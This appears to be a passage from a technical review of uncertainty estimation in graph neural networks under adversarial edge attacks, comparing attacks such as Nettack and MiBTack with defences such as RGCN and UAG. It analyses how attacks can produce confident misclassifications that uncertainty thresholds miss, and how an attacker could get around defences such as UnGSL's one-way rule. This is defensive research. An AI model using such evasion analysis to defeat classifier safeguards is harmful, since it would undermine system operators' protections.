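In the experiments, accuracy was higher among nodes with low uncertainty, and test nodes with added Gaussian noise usually got higher uncertainty than clean ones. According to the abstract, EFGNN is also robust to potential attacks. But the only perturbation tested was random noise on the features, so the experiments don't show how EFGNN's uncertainty responds to a false edge.

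## Does accuracy fall where uncertainty is high in an attacked graph?

Published measurements show that accuracy is lower on average among uncertain nodes than among certain ones, in both clean and attacked graphs. But an average can hide the nodes that an attack has caused the model to misclassify with high confidence, which are the ones a defender most needs to find. The number of these nodes depends on which nodes the attacker picks and how far it pushes them past the decision boundary.

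### Uncertainty peaks at the flip

Suppose a paper of class A has three neighbours, also of class A, and a simple model counts one vote for the class of each of the four papers. The probability of a class is its share of the votes. An attacker then adds edges to papers of class B, and each new neighbour adds one vote for B. The table gives the entropy in bits, which is at most 1 for two classes.

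| False edges | Share of votes for A | Prediction | Confidence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | A | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | A | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.67 | A | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.50 | tie | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.20 | B | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The entropy rises until the vote is tied, then falls while the prediction stays wrong. The model is right with one false edge and wrong with 16, but its confidence and entropy are the same in both cases, so no threshold on either measure can separate the right prediction from the wrong one.

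Sixteen false edges is a lot for a paper with three links. Zügner and colleagues would allow five changes, which would leave class A with 44% of the votes and the entropy at 0.99. If all votes counted equally, a successful attack within that budget would leave the prediction for its target almost as uncertain as possible, which would be nearly ideal for a defender.

But the votes in a GCN don't count equally. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) tried every possible change to a single edge of each target node against a trained two-layer GCN. For most nodes, at least one of these changes flipped the prediction. One such node, on Cora, had 12 links and a two-step neighbourhood made up entirely of its own class. In the voting model, that node would start with 13 votes and lose only after 14 false edges. A single edge with that much influence could carry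 a node well past the boundary, so that the node never looks uncertain. Ngo and colleagues found much lower success rates for a single edge, probably because their attackers had to plan on a surrogate model and couldn't search exhaustively on the real one.

The voting model also shows why attackers mostly add edges. With $a$ votes for A and $b$ for B, the share of A is $s = a/(a+b)$, and its derivatives are

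$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial b} = -\frac{a}{(a+b)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial a} = \frac{b}{(a+b)^2}.$$

While A has the larger share, adding a little weight to a B edge lowers that share more than removing the same weight from an A edge. If all the neighbours belong to A, weakening one of their edges doesn't change A's share at all. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) derives a similar result for a GNN's confidence and concludes that gradient-based attacks will mostly add edges between classes. This fits the high proportion of such insertions among Mettack's changes.

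The prediction of B after 16 false edges may not be an error, although the experiments count it as one because they score every prediction against the original label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) argues that a large enough change to the edges can also change the correct class, and uses the term *over-robustness* for a model that keeps predicting the old class anyway. When DICE made as many changes as the target had links, the paper's measure of over-robustness for a GCN was 34% in the setting where the features were least informative and 0.3% where they were most informative. Adding false citations to a paper on neural networks doesn't change its subject, so the original label seems the right standard for citation graphs. In a social network, links may partly define the group a person belongs to, so an uncertain or changed prediction is less clearly a mistake.

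### Accuracy and node diversity

*Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct measurements on attacked graphs. It introduced UAG, a defence that gives uncertain nodes less weight. UAG relies partly on node diversity because attacks usually add edges between classes, which should raise the number of different labels near a node.

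Feng and colleagues plotted accuracy among nodes whose diversity exceeds a threshold, both for the clean graph and for graphs where DICE or Mettack had changed 20% of the edges (about 1,090 changes on Cora). In all three cases, accuracy usually fell considerably as the threshold rose. In separate plots, accuracy also fell as either of UAG's two uncertainty estimates rose. UAG's model uncertainty is the variance across predictions with Monte Carlo dropout. Its data uncertainty comes from a GCN trained to predict node diversity, so it differs from the data uncertainty in the previous section's variance formula.

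These plots support the general link between uncertainty and errors, but they omit details a defender would need. Feng and colleagues don't give the number of nodes above each threshold, so the lowest accuracies may come from only a few nodes. They also don't separate nodes that the attack flipped from nodes that the network would have misclassified anyway. They describe the plots of model and data uncertainty without naming the graph or the attack. Accuracy also falls as diversity rises on the clean graph, so the same pattern after an attack may mostly reflect papers that were already hard to classify.

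Unlike entropy, the label count can't fall when an attacker adds edges, because every existing label stays in the neighbourhood. In the voting example, diversity rises from 1 to 2 with the first false edge and stays there, so the 16-edge attack doesn't look safer than the two-edge attack. However, the count ignores proportions, so a paper with one neighbour from another class and 30 from its own gets the same diversity as a paper whose neighbours are evenly split between two classes.

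Diversity also grows with the number of neighbours. If each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of sharing a paper's class, the chance that they all share it is 51% for a paper with three neighbours, but only 0.1% for a paper with 30. The well-connected paper almost always looks diverse, although it should be harder to attack.

Feng and colleagues label 10% of the nodes and count only those when they compute the training targets for data uncertainty. If a paper has 30 others within two steps, an average of three are labelled, so the count is usually much lower than the true diversity.

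*Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) instead uses the entropy of the labels or features in a node's neighbourhood, also assuming that attacks connect unlike nodes. This measure accounts for proportions. But in the voting example, the label entropy is the same as the entropy in the table, which falls again once the false neighbours outnumber the true ones.

### How many edges it takes to flip a node

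Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest number of edge changes that makes the network misclassify each node, and used that number as the node's robustness. Their attack, MiBTack, runs projected gradient descent within a budget of edge changes, which it lowers after each success and raises after each failure. The attacker knows the model's weights.

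MiBTack made a GCN misclassify all 250 target nodes on Cora with 330 changes in total, or 1.3 per node. Random flips and DICE each used more than 4,000. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs with many more links per node, MiBTack needed 7.8 changes per node.

Zhang and colleagues then ranked the nodes by robustness, divided them into ten groups of equal size and computed the accuracy and average confidence of each group. Both rose with robustness. Confidence was higher than accuracy in the groups whose predictions were easy to flip, and lower than accuracy in the more robust groups. The researchers suggest that GNNs may have a turning point between overconfidence and underconfidence.

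The accuracy and confidence here must come from the clean graph, since the attack leaves every target misclassified. The result therefore shows which nodes are vulnerable but not how their confidence changes under attack. It suggests that an attacker who wants to flip as many nodes as possible with a small budget will mostly hit nodes that already had low confidence, so a defender could identify many of the likely targets in advance.

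However, part of the link between robustness and accuracy follows from the definition of robustness. A node that the network already misclassifies needs no changes, so it belongs at the bottom of the ranking. The ranking must also contain many ties. If each of the 250 nodes on Cora needed at least one change, then at least 170 needed exactly one, and their order is arbitrary. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the exact position of the turning point.

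In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues plotted the classification margin of every target on Polblogs after the attack. MiBTack stops as soon as a node crosses the decision boundary, so its targets ended closer to the boundary than those of Nettack and another greedy attack. PR-BCD, with a budget equal to each node's number of links, changed the margins most but failed to flip some targets. A monitor that looks for small gaps between the top two classes should therefore detect MiBTack's targets more easily than those PR-BCD pushes far across the boundary.

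In a poisoning attack, the attacker also has a practical reason to push nodes well past the decision boundary, because training on the changed graph moves it. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues required the wrong class to win by a larger margin, up to 0.20, before retraining. On Cora and Citeseer, the targets' accuracy after retraining was close to zero. Larger margins lowered it further but required more edges. An attack designed to survive retraining is therefore likely to leave fewer borderline nodes than one designed to use as few edges as possible.

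### Underconfidence on clean graphs

Overconfidence on vulnerable nodes seems to contradict the usual finding that GNNs are *under*confident. *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (2021) was an early report of underconfidence in GCNs and in graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. In *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2022), Hsu, Shen and colleagues tested both models on seven clean graphs. The GCN's confidence was generally lower than its accuracy on six of them and roughly matched it on the seventh, Coauthor Physics. An image classifier they trained for comparison was overconfident.

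The finding has held up in more recent tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration errors on clean citation graphs with 20 training labels per class. The graphs included CoraFull, a larger version of Cora with more classes.

| Graph | ECE of GCN | ECE of GAT | GCN with temperature scaling | GCN with Huang and colleagues' method |
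|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.5% | 15.6% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Citeseer | 12.5% | 15.3% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Pubmed | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| CoraFull | 19.9% | 21.2% | 10.3% | 7.0% |

Huang and colleagues trace part of the underconfidence to *weight decay*, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In the last layer, the weights for a class act as a typical example of that class. Weight decay pulls these examples closer together, making the class scores more similar and the probabilities less extreme. Reducing the penalty only in the last layer raises confidence closer to the network's actual accuracy.

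A network can be underconfident on average but overconfident on the nodes most vulnerable to attack. Suppose 20% of nodes are easy to flip, and the network's predictions on them have an accuracy of 0.6 and an average confidence of 0.7. On the other 80%, which are robust, accuracy is 0.9 and average confidence is 0.8. Overall accuracy is then 0.84 and average confidence is 0.78. Comparing only these averages would miss the overconfidence on the vulnerable nodes.

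This matters because the usual correction, temperature scaling, divides every node's scores by the same number $T$, which the defender chooses using labelled nodes held back from training. For an underconfident network, $T$ is below 1, so the correction raises confidence everywhere. In the earlier example, one false edge produced a wrong prediction with confidence 0.60, and a second raised the confidence to 0.88. With $T = 0.5$, these become 0.69 and 0.98. The correction makes the probabilities more accurate on the clean graph, but if an attack comes later, it also raises the network's confidence in the resulting errors.

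Hsu and colleagues' graph attention temperature scaling (GATS) gives each node its own temperature, based partly on its neighbours' predictions, so it could in principle treat vulnerable nodes differently. But GATS relies on edges that an attacker can change, and Hsu and colleagues tested it on clean graphs.

### Degree and homophily as common causes

Uncertainty and errors could rise together simply because both depend on a node's position in the graph. The two obvious candidates are its number of links (*degree*) and the share of its neighbours in its own class.

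A node with few links depends heavily on each of them. Zhang and colleagues found that on Cora and Citeseer, flipping a node's prediction generally takes more changes when the node has more links. The relationship is loose, though, and many nodes fell below the fitted line, needing fewer changes than half their number of links. A defender who protects only nodes with few links would miss the ones with more links.

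Homophily affects both confidence and accuracy even without an attack. *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (2022) grouped nodes by the share of their neighbours that belong to the same class, in order to calibrate each group separately, since confidence may vary with this share. Hsu and colleagues measured something similar with predicted classes. If $n_a$ neighbours have the same predicted class as the node and $n_d$ have a different one, their score is

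$$\log\left(\frac{n_a+1}{n_d+1}\right).$$

A paper with three agreeing neighbours has a score of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which falls to 0 after an attacker adds three disagreeing ones. Calibration error was much lower for nodes with strongly agreeing neighbours. It was also lower for nodes close to the training nodes, and higher for nodes less confident than their neighbours. An attack that leaves a node near the boundary, among confident neighbours, would therefore put it in the group where confidence is least reliable.

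A small example shows how much a common cause can contribute. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 papers with uniform neighbourhoods correctly and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9. For another 100 papers with mixed neighbourhoods, it classifies 60 correctly and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6. Within each group, confidence cannot distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones. Over all 200 papers, it ranks errors below correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.75, because it reflects which group a paper belongs to. If an attacker causes the network to misclassify more of the papers with uniform neighbourhoods but keeps their confidence at 0.9, confidence will not distinguish these new errors from the correct predictions in that group.

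To rule out this explanation, an experiment would have to compare the same nodes before and after the attack, or compare nodes with similar degree and homophily. The choice of targets also matters. Ngo and colleagues point out that most studies copy Nettack's selection of ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, ten with the lowest and 20 at random. Half of the targets then come from the extremes, which makes any relationship between confidence and vulnerability look stronger than it is among ordinary nodes. The selection also tends to leave out nodes with many links; Ngo and colleagues add the ten nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest.

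Degree and homophily can't be the whole explanation, since a single false edge can change the predicted class of a node with 12 links and a uniform neighbourhood. The influence of the false neighbour also matters, and it can't be determined from the target's degree and homophily on the clean graph.

### Two attacks with the same accuracy

Even a real relationship between uncertainty and errors may not help a defender. Suppose a network classifies 100 nodes, and we sort them by confidence into five bins of 20. The table gives the number of correct predictions per bin on the clean graph and after two attacks.

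| Bin | Clean | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Next 20 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Next 20 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Next 20 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| Least confident 20 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| **Accuracy on all 100** | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| **Accuracy on the most confident 60** | 95% | 93% | 78% |
| **AUROC for finding errors** | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Each attack causes ten more errors than on the clean graph. Under attack A, almost all of the extra errors are in the two least confident bins. A defender who accepts only the 60 most confident predictions gets 93% of them right, nearly as many as before the attack. The AUROC improves because the extra errors are mostly in low-confidence predictions. Under attack B, eight of the ten extra errors are in the most confident bin, and only 78% of the 60 accepted predictions are right. The defender therefore accepts 13 errors, compared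 with four under attack A.

A plot like Feng and colleagues' would barely show the confident errors under attack B. It gives the accuracy of all nodes above an uncertainty threshold, so raising the threshold removes the most confident nodes, and their errors, first. Under attack B, the accuracy of the least confident 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 nodes is 70%, 73%, 67%, 58% and 40%. After a small initial rise, the curve falls as one would hope. On the clean graph, the corresponding values are 80%, 75%, 68%, 58% and 40%, so the two curves are almost identical from 60 nodes down.

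Real attacks differ in a similar way. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) compared the confidence of GCNs trained on graphs changed by two attacks, Meta-Self and GraD. Meta-Self, a version of Mettack, tends to attack the same low-confidence nodes repeatedly. GraD, a new attack, changes the objective so that more of the budget goes to high-confidence nodes that are still intact. Compared with Meta-Self, GraD left fewer nodes with very high confidence and fewer with very low confidence.

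Meta-Self's targets resemble those of attack A. GraD's resemble those of attack B only partly, because the bins in the table use confidence after the attack. If GraD's victims started with high confidence and ended with moderate confidence, a defender might still notice them. The published comparison gives the distribution of confidence but not the accuracy at each level, so we can't tell whether a defender would. An attacker can also target confidence directly. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an attack that raises calibration error while preserving accuracy.

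### How well recent estimators find errors

Newer methods are only slightly better at ranking errors on clean graphs. *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compared a range of estimators on the clean Cora-ML graph. The table below shows some of the results, along with each model's accuracy and ECE. The last two rows are evidential GNNs, which output evidence for each class, as Dirichlet models do. The model in the last row also passes this evidence along the edges.

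| Estimator | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a standard GNN | 80.0% | 6.4% | 0.81 |
| Confidence of a standard GNN | 80.0% | 6.4% | 0.82 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 81.6% | 6.4% | 0.82 |
| Ensemble | 79.7% | 6.2% | 0.81 |
| Graph Posterior Network | 77.7% | 12.0% | 0.82 |
| Evidential GNN | 82.2% | 7.8% | 0.83 |
| Evidential GNN with evidence propagation | 81.1% | 15.2% | 0.85 |

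Plain confidence is nearly as good as the more elaborate methods, as it was in Stadler and colleagues' tests four years earlier. The estimator that ranks errors best is also the worst calibrated in the table, so a defender would have to decide whether ranking errors well or giving accurate probabilities matters more.

When a graph differs from the training data, the kind of uncertainty that best detects errors depends on the type of difference. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) measured how well data uncertainty and model uncertainty detect errors under several such shifts. Each cell below gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for data uncertainty and then model uncertainty. This area depends on how common errors are, so the safest comparison is between the two numbers within a cell.

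| Shift | GCN with dropout | Ensemble of GCNs |
|---|---|---|
| Classes left out of training | 88.6 / 51.5 | 86.3 / 71.6 |
| Gaussian noise in the features | 76.6 / 77.6 | 72.8 / 81.0 |
| Different centrality in the graph | 45.3 / 22.6 | 46.5 / 34.1 |
| Different homophily | 52.8 / 22.2 | 50.6 / 36.4 |

Model uncertainty works better when the features are noisy, and data uncertainty works better when the nodes differ in centrality or homophily. False edges between classes change homophily, so the homophily shift is probably the closest of these to an attack, and model uncertainty would be a poor choice there. But a node that naturally has mixed neighbours differs from one whose neighbours an attacker chose for their influence.

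Data uncertainty also found errors better than model uncertainty on Roman Empire, a graph where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. This was true of all six models for which *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025) reports results on that graph, with some classes left out of training. Node diversity should be much less useful there, because a neighbourhood with many different labels is normal.

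### Accuracy after abstention

The most practical test of an uncertainty score is how much accuracy improves when a network answers only for the nodes it is sure about. Bhaskar, Gayen and colleagues (2024), in *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option*, trained a GAT with an additional output that decides whether to answer. The training loss counts errors only on the nodes that the network answers for, and a penalty keeps it from declining too often. After training, they choose the threshold for answering on a separate set of labelled nodes. They report these accuracies on 1,000 test nodes from each clean graph:

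| Share of nodes answered | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.7% | 70.1% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 86.7% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| 80% | 89.1% | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| 70% | 91.3% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| 60% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 83.2% |

Abstention works well on Cora and less well on the other two graphs. On Cora, declining to answer for 200 of the 1,000 nodes reduces the number of errors from about 184 to 87. The network would have been right on roughly half of the nodes it declined, so a person who checks them finds an error about every second time. On Pubmed, the network declines half of all nodes to gain 6.5 percentage points, and it would have been right on about 70% of those. (These estimates are approximate, because Bhaskar and colleagues trained a separate model for each share.)

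A second version of the method treats "decline" as an extra class with its own penalty. At one setting, it classified 83% of the nodes in Cora and was right on 90% of those. It always did better than rejecting predictions with low confidence. More recently, *AbstainGNN* (Zhang, Zhou and Cao, 2026) reported better accuracy than earlier abstention methods at the same rejection rates, but for classifying whole graphs rather than nodes.

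Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test any attacks, so their results may not carry over to attacked graphs. Chen and colleagues suggest that EFGNN users who need more security can set a specific uncertainty threshold. That advice assumes that the relationship between uncertainty and accuracy stays the same after the user sets the threshold, but an attacker can change that relationship.

In the voting example, suppose the defender lets the model answer only when its confidence is at least 0.75. With zero or one false edge, the model answers correctly. With two or three, it declines to answer, although its prediction is still right. An attacker who only wants to deny people an answer therefore needs two false edges. With four to 11, the model also declines, which prevents an error. With 12 or more, its confidence in class B reaches the threshold, and it gives the wrong answer.

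## Can a network resist attacks by giving uncertain nodes less weight?

A defender can also use uncertainty inside the network, before it makes a prediction. If tampered nodes tend to be uncertain, the network can give their messages less weight, so that less of the damage reaches other nodes. Wang and colleagues describe several defences that use this idea but measure uncertainty in different ways. Two early ones, RGCN and UAG, classified more nodes correctly under attack than an ordinary GCN, but it is much less clear that they did so by identifying the tampered nodes.

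### RGCN: nodes as distributions

*Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces robust GCN (RGCN). An ordinary GCN describes each node by a list of numbers. RGCN replaces each number with a Gaussian distribution, so every node $u$ has a list of means $\mu_u$ and a list of variances $s_u$. Attackers tend to connect nodes from different communities, and Zhu and colleagues expect the variances to absorb the effect of these unusual connections.

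The first layer computes both lists from the node's own features, without using any edges. The later layers average over neighbours, which requires a rule for adding Gaussians. If independent Gaussians have weights $w_u$, their weighted sum has mean $\sum_u w_u\mu_u$ and variance $\sum_u w_u^2 s_u$. RGCN applies this rule to the usual GCN weights, but first multiplies each neighbour's message by an attention weight

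$$a_u = \exp(-\gamma\, s_u),$$

which falls as the variance rises. The full layer is

$$\mu_v^{\text{new}} = \rho\left(\sum_u \frac{\mu_u \odot a_u}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}}\,W_\mu\right), \qquad s_v^{\text{new}} = \rho\left(\sum_u \frac{s_u \odot a_u \odot a_u}{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}\,W_s\right).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a node can have a low weight in one dimension and a high weight in another. $W_\mu$ and $W_s$ are trained weights, and $\rho$ is a non-linear function, which in the second formula keeps variances from going negative. With $\gamma = 1$, the value in all of Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, a variance of 0.1 gives an attention weight of 0.90, and a variance of 1 gives 0.37.

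After the last layer, RGCN draws a random sample from each node's distribution and turns it into class probabilities with softmax. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty that keeps the first-layer distributions close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

The attention could correct the prediction in the earlier example of a paper with one false neighbour. The paper and its three true neighbours each score 2 in favour of the true class, and the false neighbour scores −10. If we ignore the trained weights and give all five the same GCN weight and a variance of 0.1, the average is −0.36 and the prediction is wrong. If the false neighbour has a variance of 1 instead, its message shrinks to −3.7, the average rises to 0.71 and the prediction is right. The false neighbour's variance has to exceed about 0.32 for the prediction to be right.

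The formulas don't guarantee that an attack will raise a node's variance. The first-layer variances depend only on each node's features and the trained weights, so adding an edge at prediction time leaves them unchanged. In later layers, a node's variance depends on its neighbours' variances but not on their means. Munikoti and colleagues' formula also leaves out the means. Very uncertain neighbours add little to a node's variance. Before the multiplication by $W_s$, a neighbour's contribution is proportional to $s\,e^{-2\gamma s}$, which for $\gamma = 1$ peaks at 0.18 when $s = 0.5$ and drops to 0.007 when $s = 3$.

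Zhu and colleagues found that the average first-layer variance of nodes attacked directly with Nettack increased with the number of changed edges on all three citation graphs. However, they retrained the network after each attack, and by the published formulas, changed edges can affect first-layer variances only through the retrained weights. The increase was also small. The variance axis of their plot runs from 0.14 to 0.26, and even a rise across that whole range would lower the attention weight only from 0.87 to 0.77. Single dimensions may have changed more than the average.

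*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) points out that the original RGCN code and the version in DeepRobust, a widely used software library, match each other but differ slightly from the published formulas. In the code, each layer first applies the trained weights, then computes the attention from the resulting variances, and then averages over neighbours.

### How RGCN did under attack

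Zhu and colleagues compared RGCN with a GCN and a GAT. All three were about equally accurate on the clean graphs:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% |
| GAT | 83.0% | 72.5% | 79.0% |
| RGCN | 82.8% | 71.2% | 79.1% |

The first attack added random false edges before training, numbering from 10% to 100% of the real edges. Under this attack, RGCN was the most accurate model on all three graphs. The GAT had been the most accurate on clean Cora and Citeseer, but its accuracy dropped rapidly, so learning how much weight to give each neighbour does not by itself protect a network.

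The other attacks targeted single nodes. RL-S2V, which uses reinforcement learning to choose which edges to change, attacked at prediction time. Nettack attacked before training, either directly on the target or through other nodes. RGCN was again more accurate than both other models in every comparison, with up to ten changed edges per target (five for direct Nettack). Direct Nettack still rapidly lowered the accuracy of all three models.

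Zhu and colleagues chose target nodes from the test set with more than ten links, because they said such nodes tend to be more valuable. The average paper in Cora has about four links. Five changes amount to less than half of a target's links, and Ngo and colleagues later found in a benchmark that predictions for well-connected nodes are much harder to flip. We therefore can't tell from the plots how well RGCN protects a typical paper.

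The explanation for RGCN's success also doesn't match the targeted tests. Zhu and colleagues argue that attacked nodes have large variances, so they get small weights and do less damage to *other* nodes. But the targeted tests measure accuracy on the attacked nodes themselves, which are harmed by the messages they receive. A high variance at the target can even make its prediction worse, because it also shrinks the target's message to itself. In the example, if the target has a variance of 1 and all its neighbours, including the false one, have 0.1, the average falls from −0.36 to −0.58.

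RGCN's advantage on these nodes must therefore have another source. The false neighbours may have had higher variances than the true ones, or the random sampling during training may have made the network less sensitive to changes in its input. Zhu and colleagues tested the attention separately by varying $\gamma$ on Cora. Networks with attention were more accurate than the one without it ($\gamma = 0$), and the gap widened as more false edges were added. Setting $\gamma$ too high lowered accuracy, probably because it also blocked messages along real edges. But this test used random edges, so it doesn't explain the results under Nettack. The attention also works on each dimension separately, so it may have helped by suppressing unreliable dimensions across the whole graph rather than unreliable nodes.

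### UAG: one weight from two uncertainties

Wang and colleagues criticize RGCN for ignoring data uncertainty and uncertainty from the graph's structure, relying on an assumed prior distribution, and producing poorly calibrated uncertainties. UAG, which Feng and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2021 after a 2020 preprint, tries to account for the two kinds of uncertainty that RGCN ignores. It consists of three two-layer GCNs with separate weights. Two estimate uncertainty, and the third uses their estimates to classify the nodes.

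The GCN for model uncertainty uses Monte Carlo dropout on edges and channels as well as on whole nodes and layers. By default, it keeps each element with probability 0.8. UAG then summarizes the variance of the predictions as one number per node.

The GCN for data uncertainty outputs a mean and a variance for each node. For labelled nodes, training pulls the mean towards the true label and the variance towards the node diversity among the labelled nodes within two steps. For unlabelled nodes, a second loss makes the outputs of nearby nodes similar and those of more distant nodes different. This loss relies on homophily, so if a defender trained the GCN on an attacked graph, it would also make the outputs of nodes joined by false edges more similar.

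UAG then converts each uncertainty $U$ into a weight for the node:

$$\mathrm{Att}(u) = \exp(-\zeta\, U_u), \qquad \zeta = \alpha\,\exp\bigl(-\beta\cdot\mathrm{Range}(U)\bigr).$$

$\mathrm{Range}(U)$ is the difference between the first and third quartiles of the uncertainty over all nodes, so it measures how widely the middle half of the nodes is spread. With Feng and colleagues' settings of $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 2.5$, the weights are:

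| Uncertainty of the node | Weight if the range is 0.1 ($\zeta \approx 11.7$) | Weight if the range is 0.4 ($\zeta \approx 5.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

With the narrow range, the more certain node has almost six times the weight of the other, compared with a bit more than twice with the wide range. Feng and colleagues included the range because some attacks raise the uncertainty of all nodes together, and they didn't want this to bring every edge's weight close to zero. The range only partly prevents this. If an attack doubles every uncertainty in the left column of weights, the range doubles to 0.2 and the two weights fall to 0.40 and 0.03. If the uncertainties keep growing in proportion, the weights keep falling until the range reaches $1/\beta = 0.4$. Beyond that, the weights rise as the uncertainties grow.

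Each node has one weight from its model uncertainty and one from its data uncertainty, and UAG keeps the smaller. For an edge, it takes the smaller of the weights of the two ends:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \min\bigl(\mathrm{Att}(u), \mathrm{Att}(v)\bigr)\, h_u\, W\right),$$

where the sum again includes $v$ itself, and the usual GCN factors for the number of links are left out for simplicity. An edge therefore carries little information if either end is uncertain for either reason.

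### How UAG did under attack

Feng and colleagues tested UAG on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and the rest for testing. They compared it with a GCN, a GAT and RGCN under three attacks: random false edges, DICE and Mettack. They report the results only in plots, which show a consistent order but don't allow exact comparisons.

UAG was more accurate than RGCN under all three attacks. The margin was especially clear under DICE, where both the GAT and RGCN lost a lot of accuracy as the share of changed edges grew. Feng and colleagues attribute this advantage to UAG's explicit measurement of node diversity, which DICE is designed to increase. That seems plausible, but it also makes DICE a favourable test for UAG.

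Versions of UAG that used only one kind of uncertainty also beat RGCN under random-edge attacks, and the version that used both was usually the best. In the data-uncertainty branch, training with both losses worked better than training with either alone. A larger $\alpha$ and a smaller $\beta$ penalise uncertainty more strongly. This raised accuracy when the attacker changed many edges, until the penalty blocked too much useful information.

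RGCN was the only defence among the baselines. The experiments didn't include Nettack or any other attack on single nodes, where a weakness in the minimum rule should matter most.

### The target itself gains little

With a good uncertainty estimate, an attacked node should be the most uncertain one in its neighbourhood. If it is, the minimum rule gives all its edges the node's own weight. This shrinks the messages from its true neighbours, its false neighbours and itself by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

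The table shows how the weights for a range of 0.1 affect the five-node example. A certain node ($U = 0.05$) has a weight of 0.56, and an uncertain one ($U = 0.2$) has a weight of 0.10. The three true neighbours are certain throughout.

| Target | False neighbour | Weight of the false edge | Weight of the other messages | Average score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain | certain | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.22 | wrong |
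| uncertain | certain | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.04 | wrong |
| uncertain | uncertain | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.04 | wrong |
| certain | uncertain | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.70 | right |

UAG corrects the target's classification only if the false neighbour is more uncertain than the target. When the target is uncertain, the score shrinks towards zero without changing sign. If this is the last layer, confidence in the wrong class is 0.51, compared with 0.60 without weighting. The lower confidence could help a defender who abstains on uncertain nodes, but it doesn't correct the error.

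A second layer doesn't obviously help. After the first layer, the target's own description has a factor of 0.10, while its neighbours' descriptions have factors of up to 0.56. If all four neighbours have a factor of 0.56 and the five descriptions would otherwise count equally, the target's share in its own next description falls from 20% to about 4%, while each neighbour's share, including the false one's, rises from 20% to about 24%.

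Giving an attacked node less weight helps only its neighbours. A node that averages over itself and three certain-looking neighbours gives each of the four a share of 25%. If one of those neighbours has been attacked and has a weight of 0.10, its share falls to between 5% and 6%. This limits how far the damage spreads, which helps in a global attack, where accuracy over the whole graph counts. It helps less in a targeted attack, since Nettack was far more effective when it attacked the target directly than through other nodes.

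Which end of a false edge is more uncertain depends on the attack. In a direct attack with several changes, the target gets all the false edges while each false neighbour gets only one, so the target will often look more uncertain. Node diversity may not distinguish the two ends at all. Suppose an attack links a target paper on neural networks, whose surroundings are all on the same subject, to a theory paper surrounded by theory papers. Both papers then have two labels within two steps, and so do the target's true neighbours, since each is two steps from the theory paper. If every label were known, all the nodes that send messages to the target would have a diversity of 2, so weights based on diversity would be equal. The GCN that predicts diversity may give somewhat different values, but the quantity it learns to predict doesn't single out the false neighbour.

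A one-way rule would avoid the equal scaling. Han, Hao and colleagues use one in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Structure Learning* (2025), where they introduce UnGSL, an add-on for methods that learn which edges a graph should have. UnGSL multiplies the weight of an edge from $u$ to $v$ by

$$\psi\left(e^{-H_u} - \varepsilon_v\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \begin{cases}\tau\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x), & x \ge 0,\\ b, & x < 0,\end{cases}$$

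where $H_u$ is the entropy of the sender, $\varepsilon_v$ is a threshold that the network learns for each receiver, $\tau = 2$, and $b$ is a small constant. An uncertain node can thus still receive full messages from certain ones, while its own messages to them shrink.

On clean graphs, the one-way rule made only a small difference. With it, a network classified 85.8% of nodes correctly on Cora, compared with 85.0% when Han and colleagues made the weights symmetric. On Citeseer, the figures were 73.9% and 73.7%. Neither experiment involved an attacker, who could get around a one-way rule by choosing a false neighbour that the network classifies with high confidence. UnGSL would then leave the false edge at full strength or amplify it, because $\psi$ lies between 1 and about 1.46 for a sender above the threshold when the threshold isn't negative.

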